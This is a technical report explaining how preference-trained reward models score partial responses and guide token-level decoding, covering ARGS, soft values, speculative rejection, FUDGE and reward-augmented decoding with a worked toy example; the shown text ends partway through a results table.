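# Training preference models on partial responses and decoding from token-level policies

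## Preferences, rewards and the choice of the next token

Reward-guided text generation is a family of methods that steer a language model while it produces a response, without changing the model itself. A second model, the reward model, scores responses by how much people tend to prefer them, and these scores shift the probabilities of the next token. The methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: developers train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Reward-guided generation keeps the first two steps but replaces the third by applying the scores during generation.

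People judge finished responses, but a language model must choose each token before the response is complete. Guiding that choice requires a score for a partial response that no annotator has judged.

### Tokens and prefixes

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The decoding program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It may draw the token at random according to the probabilities or always take the most probable one, as in the greedy setting that *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes. Generation in which each output becomes part of the next input is called autoregressive.

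Write $y = (y^1, \dots, y^n)$ for a response and $y^{1:i}$ for its first $i$ tokens. Such a beginning is a prefix; the literature also speaks of partial responses and partial sequences. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1}).$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the actions are tokens, and the base policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the frozen language model that proposes next tokens. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one way to factorise a distribution over texts. That factorisation is always available, though, because any distribution over whole responses has next-token probabilities, even if no one can compute them.

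The running example is a toy language whose responses have two tokens. The first token is a or b and the second is 1 or 2, so the four possible responses are a1, a2, b1 and b2. The base policy is uniform, so each token has probability 1/2 wherever it can occur and each response has probability 1/4.

### From comparisons to rewards

Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt. An annotator marks the better response in each pair, so one is preferred ($y_w$) and the other rejected ($y_l$). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

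To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each item has a positive strength $p$ and that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. If one writes each strength as $p = e^{r}$, the probability depends only on the difference of the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

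The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which equals 1/2 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive differences. The model makes an assumption about people's preferences. For example, it cannot represent annotators who prefer a1 to b1, b1 to b2 and b2 to a1. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

The four responses in the running example, a1, a2, b1 and b2, have rewards of 2, −2, 1 and 0 respectively. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model would choose a1 over b1 in 73.1% of comparisons, a1 over a2 in 98.2%, and b2 over a2 in 88.1%. This artificial example uses rewards chosen to make the methods in later sections disagree, and its figures were calculated for this report. It is not evidence that one method is better than another, because other rewards would favour other methods.

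In practice the rewards are unknown and a neural network has to estimate them. The usual design, in Lambert's account, takes a language model and adds a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. Training then minimises the negative log-probability of the annotators' verdicts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

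Suppose the network gives a1 a score of 2 and b1 a score of 1. A comparison adds 0.313 to the loss if the annotator chose a1 and 1.313 if the annotator chose b1. The gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude $1 - \sigma(1) = 0.269$ in the first case and 0.731 in the second, so choices that contradict the current scores change them more. Fitting this loss to finished responses alone produces a full-response reward model.

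The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the data cannot determine their overall level. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to all scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. In the running example, rewards of 12, 8, 11 and 10 would describe the annotators' preferences exactly as well as 2, −2, 1 and 0. So a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. Rafailov and colleagues mention the common remedy of shifting the rewards to average zero for each prompt. They also prove that the shift does not change the optimal policy, for a reason the next formula shows.

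### The distribution that RLHF aims at

It might seem natural to look for the policy with the highest expected reward. In the example that policy would always write a1. With a learned reward the policy may instead exploit the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, and Rafailov and colleagues add that generation could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy:

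$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance, so a larger $\beta$ gives the reward more weight. Many papers, including that of Rafailov and colleagues, put $\beta$ in front of the penalty instead, so it divides the reward in the resulting formulas. Here $\beta$ multiplies the reward throughout.

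The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence over full responses splits into a sum of expected penalties on individual tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states this equivalence for the case where later steps are not discounted. Implementations use it to apply the penalty token by token, while the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response.

The maximisation has a closed-form solution, the KL-regularised optimum:

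$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log Z(x) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)\Big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the same argument and a Bayesian interpretation, in which the base policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the likelihood of success, and the optimum is the posterior over responses given success. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward does not change $\pi^*$, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor $e^{\beta f(x)}$.

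With $\beta = 1$ the running example gives these probabilities:

| Response | Reward | Base probability | Exponentiated reward | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 0.25 | 7.389 | 0.657 |
| a2 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.135 | 0.012 |
| b1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.718 | 0.242 |
| b2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.089 |

The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.532 and a divergence from the base policy of 0.499, for a net value of 1.033. A policy that always writes a1 gets the full reward of 2, but its divergence is $\log 4 = 1.386$, so its net value is only 0.614. The base policy has zero divergence, so its net value equals its average reward of 0.25.

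### Changing the weights or leaving them alone

The formula for the optimum does not give a practical way to sample from it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The two best-known approaches change the language model's weights until its probabilities come close to $\pi^*$. In the first, developers generate responses with the current model, score each by its reward minus the penalty, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy.

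Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without both the separate reward model and the sampling. They solve the closed form for the reward,

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x),$$

and insert it into the Bradley-Terry formula. The two responses of a pair share a prompt, so the awkward term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

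$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(y_l)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of the model being trained, and $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under this model divided by its probability under the base policy. The language model therefore also acts as a reward model, and *From r to Q* (2024) extends this interpretation from whole responses to single tokens. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) found that DPO matched or improved on PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

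Both routes require fine-tuning a copy of the language model. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that most users lack the hardware for large-scale fine-tuning, whereas a reward model can be much smaller than the model it guides. In their dialogue experiment, it was about one-twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter base model. They also point out that the same reward model can guide other base models, while DPO requires a new training run for each one. Guiding generation with a reward model does require extra computation for every response.

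The simplest way to use a reward model with frozen weights is best-of-N, which samples N full responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In the running example, best-of-4 returns a1 with probability 0.684, close to the optimum's 0.657. The method scores only finished responses, which is what the reward model learned to do, and Rashid and colleagues treat it as a strong baseline. But it does not improve the candidates during generation. With N = 10, as in their experiments, generation takes ten times as much compute as a single response, and the method discards nine of the ten responses.

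### The exact next-token policy

Guidance at every token would avoid that waste, and the closed form already contains the right probabilities for it. The probability that a response from the optimum begins with a given prefix is the total probability of all responses that begin that way. Summing over the possible continuations $c$ of the prefix gives

$$\pi^*(y^{1:i} \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{1:i} \mid x)\sum_{c}\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, y^{1:i})\, e^{\beta r(x,\,y^{1:i}c)}.$$

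The sum is the average of the exponentiated reward when the base policy finishes the response. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive this formula for targets of a more general kind, where any non-negative function of the full response may stand in place of $e^{\beta r}$. For rewards it is convenient to bring the average back to the scale of the reward. The result is the soft value of the prefix:

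$$V(x, y^{1:i}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{c}\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, y^{1:i})\, e^{\beta r(x,\,y^{1:i}c)}.$$

The soft value of a finished response equals its reward, because there are no continuations left to average over. For the empty prefix $\varnothing$, it equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)$. For prefixes between these two extremes, it depends on the base policy as well as the reward, so the same prefix can have different soft values under two language models. *Soft Policy Optimization* places the soft value between the average reward of the continuations, which it approaches as $\beta$ goes to zero, and the best reward among them, which it approaches as $\beta$ grows without limit.

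Dividing the probability of a prefix by the probability of the same prefix without its last token gives the exact next-token policy:

$$\pi^*(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1})\; e^{\beta\left(V(x,\,y^{1:i}) - V(x,\,y^{1:i-1})\right)}.$$

A token becomes more probable than under the base policy when it raises the soft value, and less probable when it lowers it. No further normalisation is necessary, because the soft value of a prefix already averages over its next tokens:

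$$e^{\beta V(x,\,y^{1:i-1})} = \sum_{v}\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y^{1:i-1})\, e^{\beta V(x,\,y^{1:i-1}v)}.$$

Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a whole response gives an exponent in which every intermediate soft value occurs twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, leaving only $r(x,y) - V(x,\varnothing)$, so the product is again the KL-regularised optimum. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a result of the same form and calls this cancellation telescoping.

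Other scores lack this property. Take any score $s$ for prefixes, multiply the base policy's probability for each candidate token by $e^{\beta s}$, and renormalise. The result is a perfectly good distribution over next tokens, the token-level policy of that score. Along a whole response, however, it produces

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{i} s(x, y^{1:i})\right)}{\prod_{i} Z_i(x, y^{1:i-1})},$$

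where $Z_i$ is the normaliser at step $i$. The scores of all prefixes pile up in the numerator, and in general the normalisers do not remove them. There is a little slack. One may add the same constant to the scores of all candidates that compete for one position after one prefix, since renormalising takes it out again. Apart from that, a token-level policy reproduces the optimum only if its score is the soft value.

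The calculation for the running example takes a few lines. Prefix a leads to a1 or a2 with equal probability, so its soft value is $\log\big((7.389 + 0.135)/2\big) = 1.325$. Prefix b has $\log\big((2.718 + 1)/2\big) = 0.620$. The two first tokens are equally probable under the base policy, and the exact probability of starting with a is therefore

$$\frac{e^{1.325}}{e^{1.325} + e^{0.620}} = 0.669,$$

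which agrees with the table, where a1 and a2 together have 0.657 + 0.012. After a, the second token is 1 with probability 0.982; after b, with probability 0.731. The product 0.669 × 0.982 returns the 0.657 of a1. The soft value of the empty prefix is 1.033, the same number as the net value of the optimal policy earlier.

The preference for a depends on the strength of the guidance, $\beta$, as well as on the rewards. The continuations of a earn 0 on average and those of b earn 0.5, but the soft value favours a because the exponential gives so much weight to the single good continuation a1. When $\beta$ is below about 0.28, the exact policy starts with b more often than with a.

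Computing each soft value in the toy language requires a sum of two terms. Each additional remaining token multiplies the number of terms by the vocabulary size, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and twenty tokens remaining, the sum has about $10^{94}$ terms, each with its own base-policy probability and reward. Zhao and colleagues and Rashid and colleagues both regard exact computation as intractable for this reason. The decoding program could average over sampled continuations instead, but it would have to do this for every candidate token at every position. The estimate would also depend heavily on whether the sample included the rare continuations with high rewards. Even in the toy language, a1 supplies 98% of the sum for prefix a.

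A practical method must therefore replace the soft value with an approximation or some other number, and the preference data do not determine which. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) makes the general point that a verdict on a finished response does not determine how the reward should be divided among its tokens, and that a learned model can infer a division only by adding structure from data or prior knowledge. The average reward of the continuations would give a score of 0 to prefix a and 0.5 to prefix b, while the reward of the best continuation would give them 2 and 1, so the choice of first token depends on which score is used.

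## Scoring unfinished responses with a model trained on finished ones

The easiest way to approximate the soft value is to use the output of an existing reward model. A full-response reward model accepts any string of tokens, so it returns a number even for half a sentence. *ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses that number to guide decoding and requires no training beyond that of an ordinary reward model.

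### How ARGS chooses a token

At each position the base policy proposes its $k$ most probable next tokens. The decoding program appends each candidate $v$ to the prefix, passes the longer text to the reward model, and adds the weighted reward to the candidate's log-probability:

$$s(v) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y^{1:i-1}) + w\, r(x, y^{1:i-1}v).$$

With $w = 1.5$, the weight in the main experiments, a reward advantage of 0.67 offsets a token being 2.7 times less probable than another candidate. The reward model scores only the top $k$ candidates, which limits computation and prevents a high reward from leading to the choice of a token that makes no sense in context.

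The greedy version of ARGS takes the candidate with the highest $s$. The stochastic version draws a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{s(v)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$, this distribution is the token-level policy of the full-response reward model with $\beta = w$, restricted to $k$ candidates. Khanov and colleagues used $\tau = 0.7$, which raises the effective $\beta$ to 2.14 and also sharpens the base policy's probabilities.

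Each new token takes one call to the base policy and $k$ calls to the reward model. Both models can reuse their computations for the shared prefix, so the computation per token grows by a factor of about $k$ if they are equally large, and by less if the reward model is smaller. Generating a response took 1.9 times as long as with ordinary greedy decoding when the base model had 2.7 billion parameters, the reward model was much smaller and $k = 10$.

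### The original experiments

The main test used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses, then trained a reward model from the fine-tuned model. The reward model scored the preferred response higher in 74.58% of the validation pairs. On the test prompts, the average reward was 5.73 with plain greedy decoding and 6.87 with greedy ARGS at $k = 10$.

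The paper reports this gain as 19.56%, but the percentage means very little because the overall level of the rewards is arbitrary. Subtracting 5 from all of them would turn the same improvement into one of about 156%. A bigger worry is that the same reward model steered the outputs and scored them. Higher scores show that the steering raises that model's reward, but they cannot show that people would like the text better.

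Khanov and colleagues had GPT-4 rate pairs of responses to 300 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. ARGS won or tied in 64.33% of comparisons with greedy decoding and 62.00% with contrastive search, a decoding rule that discourages repetition. It won or tied in 55.33% of comparisons with nucleus sampling and 54.33% with top-k sampling, the two common ways of sampling from the more probable tokens. Because ties count in favour of ARGS, a method compared with a copy of itself would score above 50%, and with 300 prompts the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points. The results against sampling are therefore unconvincing, though the lead over greedy decoding is large enough to be convincing. But greedy decoding is a weak baseline. In one published example, its output repeats the same question to the user about strings of Christmas lights twice in a row, and a reward term might help simply by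 breaking such loops.

A second test used small OPT models on Stanford Human Preferences, another dataset of paired responses. With a base model of 1.3 billion parameters and a reward model of 350 million, ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98, against 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as PPO in 72.33% of comparisons. The PPO run used the default settings of a public code library, so a carefully tuned run might have done better. ARGS remains a standard baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the greedy version for its token-level comparison, with $k = 25$ and a weight of 0.5 or 1.0.

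### What the loss leaves undetermined

Rashid and colleagues object that ARGS relies on a score with no defined meaning. Their Theorem 1 states that a reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may assign any values to unfinished ones.

The proof counts equations and unknowns. Suppose that each token makes a contribution $t$ to the reward, and that the score of a prefix is the sum of the contributions so far:

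$$r(x, y^{1:i}) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} t(y^j \mid x, y^{1:j-1}).$$

Training determines the left-hand side only where the response is complete. Every prefix, finished or not, has one equation and one unknown contribution, and each unfinished prefix also has an unknown score, so there are more unknowns than equations. The running example has six equations, for a, b, a1, a2, b1 and b2, and eight unknowns, which are the six contributions and the scores of a and b. The scores of a and b can therefore take any value. If a has score $c$, the tokens 1 and 2 after it contribute $2 - c$ and $-2 - c$, and the full responses still score 2 and −2.

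The same conclusion follows without counting, because the loss contains $r$ only at finished responses. Changing $r$ at unfinished ones therefore does not affect the loss, and collecting more comparisons of finished responses would not change this.

Rashid and colleagues give an extreme example of the problem, a reward model that scores every unfinished prefix as zero. Guidance then multiplies every candidate's probability by $e^0 = 1$, which leaves the base policy unchanged until the last token. In the running example, the first token is "a" with probability 0.5 instead of the exact 0.669. The second token has the right probabilities given the first, because the reward model scores finished responses correctly.

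| Response | Optimum | All prefix scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.657 | 0.491 |
| a2 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| b1 | 0.242 | 0.366 |
| b2 | 0.089 | 0.134 |

The average reward is 1.330, compared with 1.532 at the optimum. The loss looks modest only because one of the two tokens still receives guidance. In a 200-token response, only one token in 200 would receive it.

The training loss allows worse cases than this. A reward model that scored prefix a at −3 and prefix b at 3 would fit the annotators' choices equally well. Its token-level policy would begin about one response in 400 with a, even though a1 is the best of the four responses.

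### How trained reward models behave on prefixes

Theorem 1 describes what the loss permits, not what a network learns. Any finite set of comparisons also leaves the scores of unseen finished responses undetermined, yet the reward model of Khanov and colleagues ranked about three quarters of its validation pairs correctly. A network applies the same weights to every text, so training on some texts changes its scores for others. However, unseen finished responses resemble the training data, whereas a prefix may stop in the middle of a sentence, so experiments are needed to show how well a reward model generalises to prefixes.

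In the 2025 revision of their paper, Rashid and colleagues report a small check. They drew 40 pairs of human-written summaries from a dataset of Reddit posts. They cut a quarter of the pairs at 25% of their length, a quarter at 50% and a quarter at 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people then chose the summary in each pair that looked more promising, or declared a tie. After removing the ties, the researchers compared these choices with the ranking by a full-response reward model:

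| Share of the summary shown | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

Agreement was at chance level on every truncated group, but this is weak evidence against the reward model because each group had only about ten pairs even before the ties were removed. Eight agreements out of ten are compatible with a true rate between 44% and 97%, and five out of ten with a rate between 19% and 81%. People also find it hard to say which of two fragments is more promising, so low agreement may be due to their guessing as much as to the reward model. A better test would compare the score of a prefix with the score of the completed response.

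The performance of ARGS is evidence that prefix scores are not arbitrary. In Rashid and colleagues' own summarisation experiment, with GPT2-large as the base model and 100 test prompts, ARGS reached an average reward of 1.57 (standard error 0.21), compared with −0.11 (standard error 0.28) for unguided top-k sampling. Some of the gain may come from choosing tokens greedily, which the baseline did not do. In dialogue with Llama-2-7b the gain was smaller, from −1.42 to −0.97, with standard errors of about 0.2. In English-to-German translation, ARGS scored lower than plain greedy decoding on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, with 29.4 against 31.7 and margins of about 3.5 points on both figures.

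More direct evidence comes from attempts to reduce the compute that best-of-N needs. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) generate many responses at once on a single GPU until its memory is nearly full. An ordinary reward model then scores the unfinished responses, and a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, such as the bottom half, is discarded. The rest continue until the memory fills up again. The method returns the finished response with the highest reward.

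A reward model trained on finished responses can usefully score unfinished ones only if responses that end up scoring well also tend to score well early. Sun and colleagues tested this on 1,000 responses to one prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a reward model based on Mistral-7B to score each response after 256 tokens and again at the end. The early and final scores were substantially correlated. If they had known in advance what the best final response would score at token 256, they could have stopped every response scoring below that and saved about 85.5% of the tokens while keeping the best one. Early and final scores were also positively correlated within each of 100 further prompts.

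Speculative rejection still did well in practice, where the cut-off is unknown. With Llama-3-8B, it reached rewards on one processor that ordinary best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 processors to reach. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments broadly confirmed the gain in quality. On average over three base models, it preferred the output of speculative rejection to that of best-of-120 in 66.17% of comparisons, and the output of best-of-3840 to that of best-of-120 in 62.89%. With Mistral-7B, however, best-of-3840 was ahead, at 76.13% against 69.42%.

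Later papers measured the correlation. *InCo-DPO* (2025) took five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each instruction in the UltraFeedback dataset, scored the first 100 tokens and the full text of each with the reward model ArmoRM, and reports a correlation of 0.81 between the two scores. This probably overstates how useful partial scores are for guidance, for two reasons. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. Guidance also depends on ranking responses to the same prompt, but the coefficient appears to pool responses to different prompts, and a prompt that receives high scores overall will raise the partial and final scores together.

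In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) measured how the correlation between partial and final scores changed as responses grew. They divided responses from Llama-3.1-8B to 50 HH-RLHF prompts into blocks of equal length and scored the partial responses with a general-purpose reward model of about 300 million parameters. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau, which compares rankings rather than values, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Ignoring ties, this means the partial scores put 71% of pairs in their final order after one block and 92% after three. Some rise is inevitable, because later prefixes share more text with the finished response.

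The weak early signal was still useful. Quamar and colleagues generated several candidates for each block and kept the one with the highest score. This worked best when they used most of the budget on the first blocks. On HH-RLHF with Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting responses to unguided output for 78.00% of prompts, compared with 68.67% for best-of-30 with the same budget.

In mathematics the correlation appears sooner. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, tested process reward models, which learn to score each step of a solution. The score after 32 tokens of a step had a correlation above 0.78 with the score of the whole step, and after 64 tokens the correlation was above 0.9. But this was an easier test, because the end of the current step is much closer than the end of the response, and these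 models had learned to score unfinished solutions, though not unfinished steps.

### Ranking passages and choosing tokens

All these measurements concern passages of dozens or hundreds of tokens. In ARGS, the reward model has a harder task, because it has to separate two texts that are identical except for the last token. A toy model by Cheshmi and colleagues, in which every token adds an independent random amount of equal variance to the score, helps show how different the two tasks are. For separately generated responses of $L$ tokens, the score after $i$ tokens has a correlation of $\sqrt{i/L}$ with the final score. Halfway through a 200-token response, the correlation is 0.71. If the amounts are normally distributed, the scores at that point put 75% of pairs in their final order.

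When two candidates for token 100 follow the same 99 tokens, the contributions of the shared tokens cancel, so the two prefix scores differ only by the contribution of one token. The final scores differ by that contribution plus everything the two continuations add later. The correlation between the two differences is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.10, and the candidate with the higher prefix score also gets the higher final score in only 53% of cases.

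This would not matter if the scores were accurate. In the toy model the later tokens are unpredictable, so the score so far is the best possible guide, and a small advantage at each of 200 choices adds up. But suppose the reward model's score for each prefix has an independent random error, with a standard deviation three times that of a typical token's contribution. The correlation halfway through the response falls only from 0.71 to 0.68, but the reward model now gives the better of two candidate tokens the higher score in only 60% of cases, down from 100%. A reward model's scores can therefore correlate well over passages and still be a poor guide to choosing single tokens.

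In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Two prefixes that differ only in their last token probably share most of their error, and the shared part cancels when their scores are compared. An error that depends on the last token would not cancel, and there is some reason to expect one. The score comes from the network's state at the last token, which in training was always the end of a response. A full stop makes a prefix look finished, while a comma does not, and the scores may differ for that reason alone. The correlations over passages could not reveal such an error.

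Speculative rejection also tolerates more error in the partial scores than ARGS does. It uses only their order, which has to be just accurate enough to keep the best responses from being discarded, and then makes the final choice by scoring the finished texts. ARGS adds the scores to log-probabilities, so their size matters too. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a refusal to explain bank fraud had a partial score of 2.92 and a final score of 8.19, while a compliant answer had scores of −1.88 and −0.50. The partial scores already had the right order, but the gap between them was only 55% of its final size.

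The original ARGS experiments show a sign of the same weakness. As Khanov and colleagues increased the weight $w$, the average reward rose at first and then fell, although the same reward model guided and graded the text. They suspect that a large weight favours short-term rewards. This decline would be surprising with exact soft values. A prefix's soft value is an average over the possible next tokens, so at least one token always scores at least as high as the prefix, and a search over the whole vocabulary that always took the best token would never lower the value.

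As a remedy, Sun and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict, at any point during generation, the expected score of the finished response.

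## Predicting the final reward at every token

Training a score to predict the final reward requires a target for every prefix. If the reward of a finished response is known, it can serve as the target at each of the response's tokens. This idea is older than the suggestion by Sun and colleagues, and it began with yes-or-no properties of a text, such as whether it is formal.

### One label for every prefix

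Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, set out to make a frozen language model write text with a chosen attribute $A$. The name stands for Future Discriminators for Generation. By Bayes' rule, the next-token distribution given that the finished text will have the attribute is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1}, A) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1})\; P(A \mid x, y^{1:i}).$$

The base policy supplies the first factor, and a small classifier supplies the second. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text at every position and gave each prefix the label of the whole text. If 30% of the training texts that begin with certain words turn out to be formal, the classifier minimises its loss by assigning a 0.3 probability that a text with that beginning will be formal. It therefore learns from yes-or-no labels to estimate how likely the finished text is to be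 formal.

The clearest test gave GPT2-Medium the first line of each of 154 Shakespeare couplets and required a second line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. A rule-based checker passed 44% of the lines written with FUDGE, compared with 21% from a fine-tuned copy of the model and none from the unguided model. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, which mostly shows how narrow the checker was. In one case, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. "Clear" was already plausible after seven syllables, but the guided model wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

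The rule would be exact if the classifier were perfect and trained on the base policy's own text. The probability that a prefix leads to success is the average success probability of its continuations. This average is the sum in the earlier formula for the optimum, with $P(A \mid x, y)$ in place of $e^{\beta r}$. In the poetry test, Yang and Klein came close to using the base policy's own text by training the classifier on 10 million texts from GPT2-Medium itself. To save time, they applied the classifier only to the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

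Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used the same kind of label for a different purpose. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict this label after every token, using a squared-error loss. At test time the verifier ranked 100 finished solutions to each problem, so its predictions for prefixes never influenced which tokens the generator wrote.

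Even so, training on prefixes helped. A solution-level verifier, which predicted correctness only after the last token, learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-level verifier finished ahead. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that scoring every token helped the model judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. Most of the advantage disappeared when they trained the solution-level verifier with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the extra targets may have helped largely by reducing overfitting.

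A single sampled outcome is a noisy label. Many recent process reward models reduce the noise by sampling several continuations from the same prefix and counting how many succeed. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the resulting fraction is only an estimate. With 16 continuations and a true success probability of 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.125. They trained a model to predict both the probability and how far to trust it, treating the label as a count rather than an exact target. This raised accuracy in choosing among 16 solutions to visual mathematics problems by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. With one continuation per prefix, as in the training of Yang and Klein and of Cobbe and colleagues, the standard deviation at that probability would be 0.5, and the network has to average out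 the noise across similar prefixes.

### Graded rewards and cheap scoring

Many properties come in degrees. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no label with a number $r$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of annotators' disapproval that a comment attracted. They trained a prefix score $s$ with a squared loss that gives later positions more weight:

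$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,\big(s(y^{1:i}) - r\big)^2}{n(n+1)/2}.$$

The score that minimizes squared loss for a prefix is the average final reward of the responses that begin with it. If prefix a of the running example occurs equally often in a response with reward 2 and in one with reward −2, that score is 0.

The weights reduce the penalty for early mistakes, which is reasonable because the first few words reveal little about the final reward. In a text of 20 tokens, the last ten positions receive 74% of the total weight. When texts share a prefix, the token at position $i$ has the same factor $i$ in each of them, but the denominator is larger for longer texts. A 10-token text therefore counts 3.8 times as much as a 20-token text in the average reward that the model should learn to predict for their shared prefix. If long and short texts earn different rewards, this biases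 the prefix's score towards the rewards of the short ones.

During generation, the method samples from the $k$ most probable tokens as stochastic ARGS does at temperature 1, with $s$ as the score. The prefix score comes from a one-directional network, in which the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Adding a token leaves the earlier states unchanged, so the program can store them and compute only the new one. The scorer then processes about $km$ tokens for a response of $m$ tokens, whereas reprocessing the whole prefix for every candidate would make the total proportional to $km^2$. The stored states take up memory, which limits how many responses one processor can generate at once.

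The saving matters most when the base model is large. Deng and Raffel estimated that, with $k = 20$ and GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) as the scorer, guidance multiplies the computation per token by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 for LLaMA 65B.

Their main experiment used prompts that tend to elicit toxic text from language models. GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective, an online toxicity classifier, scored them. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model, so higher perplexity usually means less fluent text.

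| Method | Average score of the most toxic continuation | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.4 |
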